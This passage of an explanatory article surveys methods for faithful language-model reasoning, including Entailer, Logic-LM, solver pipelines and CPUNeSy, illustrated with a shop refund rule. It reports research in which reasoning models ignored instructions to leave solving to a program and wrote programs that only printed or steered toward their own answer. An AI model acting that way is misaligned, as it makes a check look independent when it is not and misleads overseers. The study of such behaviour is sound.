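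Accuracy across three models and four sets of questions averaged 74.9% with CASE and about 70% for the original models. So the loss of accuracy that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found is not inevitable, although CASE had the advantage of extra training on the same kinds of question. Answers took 4.6 seconds with CASE instead of 3.1. The larger obstacle for a shop is that CASE needs access to the model's internal workings, which companies that rent out chatbots don't normally provide.

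### Premises the model must endorse

Hiding the question doesn't show that the premises are true. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) added a check by asking the model about each premise separately. For each possible answer, the system writes premises that would support that answer, then asks whether each premise is true and whether the answer follows from them. It multiplies the resulting scores and chooses the answer with the highest product. For example, premises that score 0.9 and 0.8 and an inference that scores 0.9 give a product of about 0.65.

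The check is necessary because a model can write premises for almost anything. To support the claim that a rabbit has six legs, the system offered these:

> A rabbit is an animal.
> Animals have six legs.

Entailer works backwards from every candidate answer and chooses between them by score. This makes the comparison fairer than working backwards from a single favoured answer, which would be rationalisation.

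The system was about as accurate as asking the model directly, at roughly 75% on two sets of science questions. People judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of its explanations, compared with 34% for an earlier system called Macaw. But answering a question with four options could take six minutes, and the model sometimes accepted false premises, such as the claim that desert plants grow closer together to conserve water.

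A model's own judgment is an even less reliable check on a shop's rules, which it may never have seen. Newer systems such as VeriCoT therefore compare premises with a document where they can.

### Handing the conclusion to a solver

In all the systems described so far, a language model draws the conclusion. Two methods from 2023 give that job to a program. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), Lyu and colleagues' Faithful CoT has a model translate the question into a chain of symbolic steps, which an interpreter or planner runs. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a model translates the problem into formulas, a solver works out the answer, and a third component puts the answer back into ordinary language.

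The Logic-LM paper calls the reasoning faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". More precisely, the answer always follows from the formulas, but a bad translation makes the formulas misstate the original text.

These methods once made models much more accurate. With GPT-4, Logic-LM scored about 12 points higher than chain of thought on two sets of logic problems. That advantage has largely disappeared, according to *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026). With GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model, adding a solver changed average accuracy by less than a point on three standard sets, including those two.

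Solvers still helped with long arguments. On new problems, the two methods did about equally well with up to five steps of reasoning, but the solver was 14 points ahead with 14 to 17 steps. A syllogism has only one step, so a shop shouldn't expect a solver to make a strong model more accurate. It would use one only because nothing in the customer's file can influence the final step.

### A refund in a solver

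Suppose the shop's terms include "Items returned within 30 days are refunded", and a customer returned a kettle on day 34. A solver tests a conclusion by looking for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The table shows the results for a correct translation and for one that wrongly adds "only".

| | Correct translation | With an added "only" |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | If days ≤ 30, then refund | If refund, then days ≤ 30 |
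| Fact | Days = 34 | Days = 34 |
| Do the premises allow a refund? | Yes | No |
| Do they allow a refusal? | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Neither answer follows | No refund |

With the correct translation, the solver reports that the premises don't settle whether a refund is due, so someone should look for another rule, such as the clause on faulty goods. If the translation is wrong, the solver gives a valid proof that there is no refund, which is the wrong answer for a customer with a faulty kettle.

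The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the terms say "Only items returned within 30 days are refunded" and the model drops the "only", the solver will conclude that anything returned on day 20 must be refunded, even a used kettle. The shop's rule excludes late returns but doesn't guarantee a refund for every other return.

The choice of solver matters too. Prolog treats whatever it can't prove as false, so if the shop used it to check whether the kettle qualifies for a refund, it would return "no" even with the correct translation, as if the rule said "only".

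A translation can also be too literal. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* gives the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. A solver can't conclude that Harry gained knowledge unless someone adds that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

### When the translator already knows the answer

A model that writes formulas for a solver may find the answer itself before the solver does. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 cases in which three reasoning models wrote programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and planning tasks. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of cases they did at least some of it themselves before writing the program, and in 77% they reached a complete answer.

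Most of the programs then worked out the answer independently, so the model's effort to find it first was unnecessary but harmless. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, however, 163 (about 9%) drew on the answer the model had already found. Of these, 47 only printed that answer, while others fixed part of the solution in advance or searched in an order that led to it.

When the model's own answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that simply printed an answer was right, while 32% of the 84 independent programs were. When the model's answer was right, the two kinds of program were almost equally accurate, so a checker couldn't tell them apart by their results.

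The solver's answer depends only on the program, but the model may have written the program to produce that answer. This is again a problem with p(*m* | *x*), the step in which the model writes the program.

Warnings in the prompt reduced this kind of premature solving by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked much better. In scheduling problems, the researchers replaced every name, time and place with a placeholder such as "Person1" or "T1", and supplied the real values only when the program ran. Two of the models then wrote 97% less text solving the problems, with no loss of accuracy. However, Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 54% more reasoning per problem, partly to allow for the hidden values.

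A shop could use the same idea. The model would see only the terms and conditions and write a program with a placeholder for the number of days, which the program would read from the returns log. Since the model never sees day 34 or the note, it can't choose a rule to suit this customer. It might still add an unwarranted "only" to the rule, but the mistake would apply to every customer, and the shop could check the program once instead of every reply.

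### Checking premises before the solver uses them

Placeholders work when the facts are already in a database. When the model has to extract them from a contract or a medical record, it can get them wrong. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, add a checkpoint between the model and the solver:

1. The model proposes facts and rules from the source.
2. A checker compares them with the source and rejects any without support.
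3. The checker also rejects any "fact" that only a rule is allowed to establish.
4. The solver derives the answer from what remains.
5. The system repeats the process and declines to answer if the two results differ.

The third step deals with a trick described earlier, in which a model writes "this item isn't eligible" as its minor premise. If the shop's rules define eligibility, the model may supply the date but not the verdict. (In the main legal test, the researchers enforced this restriction only through the prompt. They later tested an automatic barrier on the recorded answers.)

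That test had 240 questions that took two to four steps to answer. Chain of thought got 84.6% right, a plain solver got 98.8%, and CPUNeSy got 97.1%. The solver therefore accounts for the improvement, and CPUNeSy's extra checks added no accuracy. Compared with the plain solver, CPUNeSy gave two fewer wrong answers but left six more questions unanswered and used about 145,000 more tokens.

The next table shows results for a Seed model and a DeepSeek model on two public datasets, one about confidentiality agreements (ContractNLI) and one about medical calculations (MedCalc). All figures are percentages, and unanswered questions count as wrong in the last column.

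| Questions and model | Chain of thought: correct | CPUNeSy: answered | Correct among those answered | Correct among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, Seed | 79.6 | 93.0 | 87.6 | 81.4 |
| Contracts, DeepSeek | 79.9 | 79.9 | 88.7 | 70.9 |
| Medical, Seed | 66.1 | 78.0 | 92.9 | 72.5 |
| Medical, DeepSeek | 71.5 | 66.6 | 95.2 | 63.5 |

CPUNeSy's answers were more reliable than those from chain of thought, but it left up to a third of the questions unanswered. This could suit a hospital or shop that has staff to handle the rest.

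Li and colleagues measured the effect of checking the source by running the contract questions with and without the check, keeping the model's proposals the same. For DeepSeek, the check stopped 63 of 252 wrong answers and 51 right ones. For Seed, it stopped 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

The contract checker was also a language model, so it could misread the source in the same way as the model that proposed the premise. Running the process twice wouldn't help with a mistake the model makes every time. On the legal questions, two models whose errors tended to recur were 7.9 points less accurate with CPUNeSy than with the better of chain of thought and retrieval.

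### Rules that resist translation

Solvers suit rules about dates, amounts and definitions. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke limited their comparison to clearly worded problems in first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "if" and "not". They warn that their results may not apply to reasoning about possibility, time and probability, which they did not test. They also note that real texts have nested clauses and ambiguous references, which could cause problems for both solvers and chain of thought.

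Generalising from examples is also difficult, because a solver that accepts only valid steps can't guess that Greg is white from another lion being white, even though the guess is reasonable. Rules with unstated exceptions, like the one about birds and flight, cause a similar problem. For example, Entailer once generated the argument that seeds are often found inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit, so seeds are often found inside a strawberry, when they are actually on the outside.

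Other rules are easy to write as formulas but hard to apply, such as a ban on refunds for "used" goods or a test of whether a restriction on speech was "necessary". Formalising such a rule leaves the hard judgement, such as whether the goods count as used, in the minor premise, which the solver does not check.

A shop could have a program compare the dates and a model or an employee decide whether the kettle is faulty. Whoever makes that decision should see the evidence about the kettle but not the note in the customer's file. Even then, the evidence may include the customer's account of the fault, and an angry account could have the same effect as the note.
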